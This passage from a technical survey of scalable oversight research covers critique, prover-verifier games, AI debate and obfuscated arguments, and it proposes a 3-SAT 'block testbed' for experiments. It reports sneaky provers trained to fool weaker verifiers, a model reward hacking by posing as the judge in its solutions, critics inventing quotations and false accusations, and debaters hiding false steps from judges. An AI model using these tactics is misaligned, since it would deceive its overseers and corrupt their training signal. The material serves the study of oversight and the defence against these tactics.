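Discrimination and critique both did better than generation, except where models could not do the task at all. The gap between discrimination and critique was positive for 3-SAT and the summaries, meaning discrimination did better, and negative for addition and reading comprehension. An appendix also lists a negative gap for alphabetising. Larger models did not consistently close the gap.

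The positive gap in 3-SAT may mean that the models could detect flaws that they did not point out, but a discriminator can also do well by using a statistical cue. In a simply planted formula, the hidden assignment makes an average of 1.71 literals per clause true, compared with 1.5 for a random assignment. A model that roughly counts true literals could pick the right answer without finding any clause that the wrong answer violates. The balanced rule for drawing clauses removes this cue.

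### How an oracle produces a negative gap

The gap can be negative, even though naming a flaw seems to require knowing that there is one. This can happen because the discriminator has to commit to a judgement, while the critic can guess at a flaw and the oracle will reject the guess if it is wrong.

Suppose a reading task has two questions with four options each, and one of the two answers is wrong. A critic that guesses at random picks the wrongly answered question half the time and the right replacement a third of the time, so one critique in six is valid. With a = 50%, this raises accuracy to 54.2%, while a discriminator that guesses at random stays at 50%. A random guess at one wrong digit in a seven-digit sum is valid only one time in 63. But a critic that narrows the likely error to two digits and names one of them will often be right, even if the model can't reliably tell whether the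 sum contains an error at all.

Saunders and colleagues regard this as a real advantage of having someone check critiques. It is misleading only as a measure of what the model knows. To measure that, the model can choose between the two answers using its own estimate of whether each critique is valid, with the oracle used only for grading. Saunders and colleagues suspected that critique would then do worse than discrimination on addition, alphabetising and reading comprehension, but did not test this.

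In the block testbed, the experimenter can calculate how far guessing gets a critic. With 120 clauses:

| Flawed certificate | Clauses it breaks | Chance that a randomly named clause is one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Random values for all variables | 15 on average | 12.5% |
| Hidden assignment with one variable flipped | 3 or 4 on average | about 3% |
| Setting that fails only the last clause the generator added | 1 | 0.8% |

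The experimenter can therefore adjust the difficulty of the critic's task by changing the number of broken clauses. This does not affect the checker, who looks up three values in every case. The critic should also see correct certificates and be allowed to answer "no flaw", so the experimenter can count false accusations.

### Training a prover against a small verifier

A critic looks for flaws in a finished answer, whereas prover-verifier games train a model, the prover, to write answers that a weaker model, the verifier, can check. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced these games in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. They rewarded the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover whenever the verifier answered "yes", even if the correct answer was "no". A good verifier accepts a true claim when given a suitable proof and never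 accepts a false claim.

One toy task is a communication problem. The prover sees a bit and sends the verifier one symbol. It cannot send "1" when the bit is 0 or "0" when the bit is 1, but it can always send one of several meaningless symbols. The verifier has to learn to accept only "1". In the other task, FindThePlus, a 10 × 10 picture of red and blue squares contains a plus sign, and the verifier must determine its colour. The verifier sees only part of the picture, at a position the prover chooses. When the prover had no plus of the right colour to show, it learned to send the position of the most similar-looking patch, and the verifier learned to reject those patches.

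Anil and colleagues proved that the game reliably leads to a sound method of checking only if the verifier commits to a strategy before the prover does and before seeing the problem. If the prover commits first, its best choice is to reveal nothing. If the verifier sees the problem before choosing a strategy, it can settle on the right answer without learning to check anything.

High accuracy in training does not show that a verifier is checking proofs, because it may have learned to recognise some habit of the prover that gives the answer away. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and trained the prover further against it, and also optimised the messages directly. Verifiers trained in the game still rejected all or nearly all false claims, while verifiers trained with a cooperative prover accepted every one. An experimenter can test an overseer model in the block testbed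 the same way, by freezing it and training a critic to make it accept invalid critiques.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the game to school mathematics with models from the GPT-4 family. They prompted one prover to play two roles, and rewarded it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect solutions in the sneaky role. In each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions that included those of earlier provers.

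They then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to judge. Over the rounds of the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. They got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

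The answer key in these experiments covered only final answers. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate portions of each solution to see where the sneaky prover put its errors, and found that the errors became more localised in later rounds. In a composed task, a program could locate each error exactly.

Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful prover was also less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, by 60% to 80%. They divided the work between a solver trained only for accuracy and a translator that rewrites the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check. On school mathematics, the solver scored 57.0%, the translated solutions 56.9%, and a prover trained in the ordinary game 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that they did not let the ordinary prover reason before writing its proof, which may explain part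 of its low score. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

### Setting what the verifier can do alone

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) uses a task in which researchers can adjust the verifier's ability instead of the problem's difficulty. The verifier has to decide whether two small networks of points are the same apart from their labels. A standard test relabels each point based on its neighbours' labels and repeats this for several rounds until the two networks look different. A verifier with fewer layers can carry out fewer rounds, so choosing pairs that need a known number of rounds sets a theoretical limit on its accuracy without help.

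The verifier could overcome this limit by asking questions. It picked a point in one network and asked the prover for the matching point in the other. The prover helped most when the verifier could not do the task alone but was large enough to learn to ask questions. When the verifier could not send messages, its accuracy did not improve.

Their second task was checking Python programs. They took human-written solutions to programming problems and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into half of them, keeping only buggy versions that still ran but failed at least one test. The median bug changed seven characters. GPT-4o acted as prover and GPT-4o-mini as verifier. The best protocols improved the verifier's accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. Part of this gain came from a weak baseline, because the verifier trained alone ended up rejecting most programs. It did much better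 once the researchers replaced some of its training verdicts with the true labels.

More recent models still make mistakes when they have to convince a strict checker. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests ten models on 100 cases in which the checker is a program. In one type of case, the model has to show that two networks are different. The checker secretly picks one network, shuffles its labels and asks the model which one it picked. If the networks are the same, the model can only guess, and after enough questions a false claim passes less than once in eight million attempts.

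GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62 of the 100 cases on average, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra passed 41. Of the 40 cases that need several rounds of questions, Sol failed eight despite having found the right method, and Terra failed seven that way. A failed proof is therefore poor evidence that a model does not know the answer. In the block testbed, the experimenter should record a critic's failure to find a broken clause separately from its failure to report one in the right form.

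### Planted errors and natural ones

Hammond and Adam-Day's bugs were easy to make and had known locations, but a critic that finds planted bugs may still miss the mistakes models make on their own. Two collections of expert-annotated errors help show the difference.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language. Some solutions include mistakes a model made on its own, and others include flaws that experts or models added deliberately. The model being tested first classifies a solution as correct or flawed, then names the flaw that the experts recorded. The table gives the best score on each task. The F1 score combines the share of correct solutions that the model recognised with the share of solutions it called correct that really were.

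| Material | Telling correct from flawed (F1) | Naming the flaw | Comparison for naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers with models' own mistakes | 0.94 | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Science solutions with flaws written by experts | 0.80 | 69% | 79% (o3 shown a correct solution) |
| Mathematics solutions with model-written flaws | 0.87 | 87% | 91% (o3 shown a correct solution) |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 77% | 60% (human experts) |
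| Arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasons | not measured | 40% | 26% (human experts) |

Noticing a flaw and naming it were separate skills. On the science solutions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct from flawed, but worse at naming the flaw. Faulty arguments for a correct verdict were the hardest, probably because a wrong verdict is itself a clue that the argument is flawed. The answer key also limits the test, since o3 agreed with the experts about the first error in a flawed science solution only 79% of the time, even when it could compare that solution with a correct one.

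*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used only natural errors. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. Each score below is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on correct material and its accuracy on incorrect material, so a verifier that accepts everything scores zero.

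| Verifier | Judging every step | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 2.5 |

Both sets of scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. The weaker models failed by accepting nearly every step, which still matters for choosing an overseer. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 62% of the wrong steps in its own solutions but only about 25% of those in solutions by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Longer reasoning raised gpt-oss-20B's score on single steps from 59.7 to 70.9, while a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgements barely changed its score.

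Pandit and colleagues argue that injected errors may not resemble the ones models make, but their results do not test this directly. One specialised verifier fell from 78.3 on an older benchmark to 37.3 on theirs, but the older benchmark also used natural errors and had easier problems. They also describe a solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. A block cannot contain this kind of error. A 3-SAT clause either holds or fails, so a certificate cannot be right but insufficiently justified.

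A block testbed allows a fair comparison between planted errors and a model's own mistakes, for the errors it can contain. The experimenter has a strong model solve blocks without code and keeps its wrong certificates. For each one, the generator alters the same block's hidden assignment until that assignment breaks as many clauses as the model's certificate does. The critic then sees both kinds of wrong certificate, mixed with correct ones. If it names a broken clause equally often for both, the experimenter can use planted errors, which take almost no work to make, in place of the model's own mistakes on these blocks.

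## Testing whether debate helps a weaker judge

A critic can find a broken clause that an overseer has no time to look for, but it may also invent flaws. In a debate, two models argue opposite sides before the judge, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. To test whether this helps, an experimenter compares the judge's verdicts after a debate with those it reaches alone and those it reaches after hearing only one model.

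### Setting up a debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. In their version, two agents take turns making short statements in a zero-sum game. An agent can win by refuting a single point, even if its opponent has made several. Human debate contests, by contrast, penalise a speaker who leaves any point unanswered.

The experimenter has to decide whether to assign the answers or let the models choose them. Assigning one model the correct answer and the other a false one guarantees that the models disagree and that one of them argues dishonestly. Letting the models choose is closer to ordinary use, but they will often agree, and if they usually tell the truth, the experiment shows little about how the judge would handle a dishonest model.

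In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let models change sides. Two models that had given different answers looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and after each exchange, each either kept its answer or adopted the other's. On three sets of expert-level questions, weaker judges averaged 62.1% accuracy with this method and 49.2% when each model had to defend its first answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models follow instructions and reason reliably, so the result does not apply to a model that is trying to mislead the judge.

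The rules must also fix what the judge sees. In the block testbed, the judge sees every statement but only one or two certificates, the overseer's usual limit. The debaters should write simultaneously so that neither gets the last word, and the experimenter should run each debate in both orders in case the judge favours the side it reads first.

The same judge then answers the same tasks under several other conditions:

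- It answers alone.
- It sees one model's answer without any argument.
- It hears a consultant who has to defend an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.
- It hears a consultant who defends an answer of its own choice.

Asking judges for their opinion before and after a debate shows whether the debate changed it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using claims about ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each person judged only one debate. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

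Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Experiments with model judges may therefore be a poor guide to how people would do. The models also started out far more accurate than the people, so they had less room to improve.

### Disputing one block

Suppose the parity of 20 blocks is 0. Debater A defends 0 and debater B has to defend 1.

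1. Each debater lists its 20 bits, and a program confirms that they add up to the debater's final answer.
2. The program marks the blocks on which the lists differ. There must be at least one, because identical lists would have the same parity.
3. The judge picks one of these blocks, say block 7, where A claims 1 and B claims 0. Both debaters submit a certificate for it.
4. Each debater may name one clause that the other's certificate breaks. The judge looks up the three values in each named clause.
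5. A debater whose certificate breaks a clause loses the whole debate.

Block 7 has exactly one solution, so no valid certificate contains the wrong bit. B can submit a certificate with a single flaw, but A can point to the flaw, so the judge reads one or two clauses instead of 2,400. Even if the debaters could not name clauses, the judge would only have to read the 120 or so clauses of block 7.

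The same judge would do much worse with a consultant. A consultant can best hide a lie by changing only one block, though in a debate this would lead the judge straight to the false block. The consultant can then submit 19 valid certificates and one flawed one. If the judge has time to check two of the 20, it finds the flawed one 10% of the time. When it finds no flaw, its best choice is to accept, so it is right about every true claim and a tenth of the false ones. If half the claims are false, its accuracy is 55%.

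In this design, the number of blocks should not affect the judge's accuracy in a debate. A judge that settles 95% of single-block disputes correctly should get 95% of debates right, whether there are 5 blocks or 50. If accuracy falls as blocks are added, the judge may be losing track of where it is in the problem or basing its decision on something other than the disputed block.

The prediction assumes that the honest debater has every block right. A model that gets 99% of blocks right will complete only 82% of 20-block tasks without a mistake, and it can lose if the judge picks a block it got wrong. Giving both debaters a solving program prevents this. Winning on one block proves only that the opponent's list contains an error. The verdict on the final answer is still reliable, because a debater with a correct list can win on any disputed block, and a debater with the wrong final answer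 cannot have a correct list.

Comparing two lists becomes impractical with thousands of blocks, but the debaters can repeatedly halve the dispute. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below some very large number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge has to add and subtract along the way, then check whether that number is prime. The parity tree lets the debaters narrow a dispute about blocks in the same way, and doubling the number of blocks adds only one step.

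Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how few bits a judge has to read in general. One debater writes out the result of every step in a computation, and the other points to a step that does not follow from its inputs. With s steps, the judge reads log₂(s) bits to learn which step is in dispute and three more for that step's result and two inputs, or about 23 bits for a computation of a million steps. They also proved that the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits for any question whose answer depends on all n bits of the input, as parity does. They assume debaters with unlimited computing power and leave open whether debates between language models would need as little reading.

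### When a certificate is enough

If one side can give the judge a certificate short enough to check, the judge does not need to hear from an opponent. For a single block, a consultant claiming the correct bit submits 20 values, and the judge checks them against 120 clauses. A consultant claiming the wrong bit has no valid certificate, so the judge rejects the claim. Debate could improve on this only by saving time.

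The "and" rule has the same problem when the answer is 0, because one certificate then settles the question. Parity always requires all 20 certificates, so debate can help a judge who cannot check them all. A judge with more time or a simple checking program would again not need an opponent.

The block testbed with parity therefore tests whether debate helps a judge with too little time, not whether it helps with questions that have no short certificate. The parity task is in the complexity class of problems for which both "yes" and "no" answers have a quickly checkable proof. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) also uses this class to describe what debate can judge.

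A game between two players can go further. In the 16-block game, a full proof that one player can force a win needs four certificates, but in a debate, the debaters simply play the game. The one who says that the first player can win moves for that player, the other moves for the opponent, and the judge checks a certificate for the one block that remains. With more moves, the saving grows:

| Moves for each player | Blocks | Certificates in a full proof | Certificates in a debate |
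|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 32 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 1 |

Here the task becomes enormous because someone has to write out every block. A quantified formula, with its "for all" and "there exists", describes a game in far less space. If the players set ten variables each, the formula can fit on a page or two, although a full strategy is too long for the judge to check. The experimenter can compute the answer key by trying all 1,048,576 ways to set the variables. The generator should select formulas so that each player wins on half of them.

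### Why more turns let debate answer harder questions

Irving and colleagues used such formulas to work out what debate could achieve in principle. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Each statement in the debate adds one quantifier to the question that H can help settle:

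| Statements in the debate | What has to be true for a "yes" | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H accepts the question | P |
| 1 | There is an x that H accepts | NP |
| 2 | There is an x that H accepts for every reply y | Σ₂P |
| Grows with the question's length | There is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂, and so on, that H accepts | PSPACE |

P contains the questions that the judge can answer alone. NP contains those for which a "yes" has a certificate x that the judge can check, such as a satisfying assignment in 3-SAT, so a single model can convince the judge. An opponent becomes useful at the next level, where the judge has to know that no reply defeats x. PSPACE contains all questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns and what state a simulated system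 reaches after exponentially many steps.

The 2018 theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which debate gives the right answer, provided that both sides play optimally. The proof uses a standard result that any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a formula with alternating quantifiers. The debaters take turns choosing values for the formula's variables, and the side with the right answer has a winning strategy. Once every variable has a value, the judge only has to evaluate H, the part of the formula that follows the quantifiers.

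Optimal play is a strong assumption, because finding the best move may take exponential time. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. With obfuscated arguments, a debater may also know that a claim is false but be unable to find the false step.

### What happened in the pixel experiments

Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. Two agents, one honest and one lying, saw the whole picture. Each named a digit, and they took turns revealing pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge was a small neural network trained on random pixels. With six random pixels, it recognised 59.4% of the digits. When the agents chose the six pixels and the liar had to name its digit in advance, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

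They compared debate with random pixels but not with a consultant, so the gain could have come from choosing informative pixels rather than from debate itself. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* describes a later version that includes a consultant. The judge saw 4 of the 36 cells in a picture, and every protocol could try the same number of selections. When judges were trained for the protocol they were judging and told which digit the agent had named, their accuracy on handwritten digits was 94.4% with consultancy and 94.1% with the best form of debate.

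Debate did better than consultancy when the judge had learned only from random cells and received no further training. When the agents searched exhaustively, the answer proposed under debate was correct 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points more often across six sets of pictures. But averaging the judge's verdicts over random cells did almost as well. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by keeping the first agent from choosing unusual cells that fooled the judge.

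Four cells alone were often enough for the judge to identify the digit. When an agent chose them to support the digit predicted by a full-picture classifier, even the untrained judge was right on 99.2% of handwritten digits. The post therefore recommends that, before comparing a consultant with debate, experimenters check that the consultant can gain by lying. In the block testbed, they can do this by having a consultant submit 20 certificates, one of them flawed, and measuring how often the judge accepts.

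### Choosing a measure

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives an example of how judge accuracy can mislead. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge would be more than 90% accurate if it believed every argument.

A consultant who is wrong half the time avoids this problem but is a weak baseline, because the judge hears only the wrong side in half the cases. Debate can then look better merely because the judge always hears the right side. Comparing debate with a judge working alone can also be unfair if the debaters reveal information the judge would not otherwise have.

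To calculate the agent score difference (ASD) instead, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues run the protocol once with the model defending the true answer and once with it defending the false one:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the model argues for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the model argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1 because they come from separate runs.

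In a simultaneous debate between two copies of the same model, the judge sees the same exchange in both runs, so p(false) is 1 − p(true). The ASD therefore carries the same information as the judge's score. In consultancy, the two measures can differ widely.

The logarithm becomes infinite when the judge gives an answer zero probability, which the judge should do in the block testbed after finding a broken clause. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore used the Brier score in their experiment. It gives a model −2(1 − p)² when the judge assigns probability p to the model's answer, so scores can differ by at most 2.

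When the consultant can hide one flawed certificate among 20, a judge that checks two and finds no flaw should put the probability that the claim is true at 52.6%. An honest consultant therefore scores −0.45. A lying one gets the same score 90% of the time and −2 when the judge finds the flaw, for an average of −0.60. The ASD is only 0.15, so the consultant has little reason to be honest. In a debate whose judge settles every dispute correctly and with certainty, the ASD is 2.

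Their own experiment used 100 school mathematics questions. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the agents were Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 models. Some agents had a calculator, but the judge never did.

| Protocol | Average ASD |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate did slightly better than the judge alone and far better than consultancy, so comparing it only with consultancy would have greatly overstated its benefit. Neither extra turns nor the choice between simultaneous and alternating statements made a clear difference. However, the questions were simple, and 100 of them are too few to draw strong conclusions from a gap of 0.13 to 0.19. The method also relies on current models being able to imitate both honest and dishonest behaviour when prompted.

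The experimenter should report both measures for the block testbed. Judge accuracy shows how often the overseer reaches the right answer, and the ASD shows whether training on the overseer's verdicts would reward honesty.

### When a critic gives the judge an advantage

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on tasks that the judge could see in full. They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. One model proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. After two rounds of simultaneous speeches, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

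The proposers were right more than half the time, so a judge could get a respectable accuracy by always agreeing. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which averages the F1 score for correct solutions and the F1 score for incorrect ones. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

The scores below come from a fuller account by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

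| Task | Debater and judge | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Grids | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Grids | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | 0.615 | 0.773 |

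Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points for three pairs and had no significant effect on the other two. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7 points, which the researchers consider the safer estimate. In the three pairs that improved, debate mostly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted, by 7 to 10 points. Accepting wrong solutions is the more harmful error in training because it rewards a model for being wrong.

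Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions must hold for debate to help. First, the critic must tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than a judge who sees only the solution. The critic was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pair, and better by less than a point in the smaller Qwen pair. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims. Among correct verdicts, the three judges that benefited from debate had done their own checking in 91% to 100% of full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, where it tended to summarise the critic's view instead.

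Even the successful judges could not reliably catch a mistaken critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of this difference probably arose because critics make mistakes on harder problems. Even so, the researchers suspect that much of debate's benefit comes from judges approving the verdict of a better classifier.

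Later speeches had no measurable effect. For the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Asking a critic once may therefore be enough for labelling answers, but the experiment does not show whether rebuttals matter when models train on the results. On code, adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap, so the gain there did not come simply from using more computing power.

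The evidence for the two conditions comes from five pairs of models, and the researchers present the conditions as a hypothesis. Both conditions held for the same three pairs and failed for the same two, so the experiment cannot show whether either one alone would be enough. The pairs that improved were also the more capable ones.

They later added three pairs on mathematics problems, and debate outperformed consultancy in two of them. For gpt-oss, macro-F1 rose from 0.682 with consultancy to 0.746 with debate. However, the judge scored 0.750 when it was given the solution without any speeches, so debate had only undone the harm caused by the consultant's arguments.

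A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 could favour debate because it rewards judges who give both verdicts about equally often. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is zero for any judge that guesses, and the gains remained significant. They accepted the commenter's other objection, that the experiment does not test what happens when a model tries to deceive the judge, because a critic who is free to agree is part of a grading system rather than an adversary.

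An experimenter can use a block testbed to test the two conditions separately. To vary the critic's advantage, the experimenter can give the critic a solving program or take it away. To see whether the judge checks, the experimenter can sometimes replace the critic's message with one that names a clause the certificate satisfies. The judge will reject this false criticism if it looks up the three values, but not if it simply trusts the critic. Fixed puzzle sets may be too easy for such tests. Elasky and colleagues had to drop saturated benchmarks, including ZebraLogic and a knights-and-knaves set.

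### Training models by debate

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method. A judge that works well on a model's first answers may fail once the model has learned the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using mathematics problems similar to those in the AIME competition. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a judge model's verdicts replace human ratings. Reward hacking means earning higher rewards by exploiting errors in those verdicts.

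The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In ordinary RLAIF, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the model's reward was the share of favourable votes. In debate, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining share. In these two conditions, the researchers used the answer key only to measure results. A third condition, which served as the ceiling, rewarded correct final answers directly.

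They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when its verdicts all match the answer key and 0 when they are unrelated to it. Under ordinary RLAIF, the reward kept rising while this coefficient and the model's accuracy fell. The model had learned to pose as the judge or the critic in comments, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

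Under debate, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy did not collapse after its peak.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RLAIF | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as reward | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between ordinary RLAIF and the ceiling. Its peak accuracy was only two points higher than that of ordinary RLAIF, but Kenton and colleagues consider lasting accuracy more important. Without an answer key, a developer would not know when to stop ordinary RLAIF before the model got worse.

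Rebuttals did help when the judge was weaker. The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Adding a critic then improved the results, and adding a reply from the proposer improved them further. With the normal judge, early experiments showed no benefit from the reply. Elasky and colleagues may have found no effect of rebuttals partly because their successful judges could already check the critic's opening.

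Debate also let the critic exploit the judge. Without a word limit, critics wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, so the researchers limited the attacks to between 50 and 150 words. Against the weakened judge, critics still invented quotations and made false accusations in capital letters. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will lead to such behaviour unless the rules restrict the players.

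*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* reports a similar problem with easier mathematics questions and Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In a single training run, the proposer ended up more accurate than with consultancy but less accurate than with direct training on correct answers. The critic learned to argue against every solution, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In the longer debate, some critics first agreed with the solution and attacked it only in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposer still improved, so rising proposer accuracy does not show that the judge is working properly.

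Training runs take a lot of compute, so *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* proposes an approximation that takes less, in which the experimenter samples many answers and critiques and keeps those that win. This can reveal some of a judge's weaknesses, but it can only select behaviour that the model already shows occasionally.

Mathematics problems have another drawback for these experiments. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, so even after a critic exposed a faulty step, the judge might still have to solve the problem itself. In the block testbed, the judge can settle a dispute by checking one clause against three values. The experimenter could restrict the critic to giving a block number and a clause number, which would prevent invented quotations and emphatic language. Comparing this version with one that allows free text would show how much the critic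 can lower the judge's accuracy by persuasion alone.

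## Building tasks in which a false argument is hard to refute

In the block testbed, a debater who can solve blocks of 20 variables knows which bit the opponent got wrong. On harder questions, a false argument may be obfuscated, meaning that both debaters know it contains a mistake but neither can find it.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe running into this problem when people debated physics questions about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The judges had to be careful readers who were weak at physics, so the team accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

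The team changed the rules several times to stop dishonest tactics. For example, some debaters made a vague statement and decided later what it meant, so the team brought in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement and had to explain it. None of the changes stopped obfuscated arguments, and the team could construct such an argument for every physics question it studied.

A debater can make a false argument hard to refute by picking a subclaim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both claims in the same way. After enough repetitions, the false step could be almost anywhere in the argument.

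Honest arguments looked much like the dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 steps. The largest gap between the debaters' probabilities for a final step was 100% versus 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. The team did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments.

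### Checking steps at random

Suppose a debater claims that 8,051 is prime. Any number that is not prime has a factor no larger than its square root, here about 89.7, so the debater splits the numbers from 2 to 89 into eight ranges of 11 and claims of each range that it contains no factor. The first seven claims are true, but the last, about 79 to 89, is false because 8,051 is 83 × 97.

If the number is small, the opponent can find the factor. If it is the product of two very large primes, a quick test still shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors. Both debaters then know that one of the ranges contains a factor, but neither knows which range.

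If one step of a k-step argument is false, a judge who checks r steps at random finds it with probability r/k. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the judge must check 19 steps of a 20-step argument, or 950 steps of a 1,000-step argument. A judge with time to check two of 20 steps finds the false one 10% of the time. This is the same rate as with a consultant in the block testbed, so the opponent hasn't helped the judge find the false step.

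Random checks work better when a false conclusion requires many false steps. If at least five of the 20 steps would have to be false, two checks find a false one at least 45% of the time, and nine checks raise that to at least 95%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support only arguments that are robust in this way or short enough to check. The PSPACE theorem isn't subject to this limit, but only because it assumes optimal play, which here would mean factoring the number.

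### Hiding a false step from both debaters

An experimenter who multiplies two large primes knows which range contains the smaller one. Each range has to be equally likely to contain it. When both primes have the same number of binary digits, the smaller one is always above 70% of the square root of their product, so if the ranges had equal width and started from 2, the lower ones could be ruled out immediately. Even with better ranges, this is a poor debate task, because the honest debater can show the judge a short certificate, a calculation proving that the number isn't prime, and the judge then doesn't need to know where the factor is.

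Barnes and Christiano also describe a construction in formal logic that does not have this weakness. To defend a claim F, the debater chooses an unrelated statement P that nobody can settle, and makes two claims:

- If P is true, then F is true.
- If the first claim is true, then F is true.

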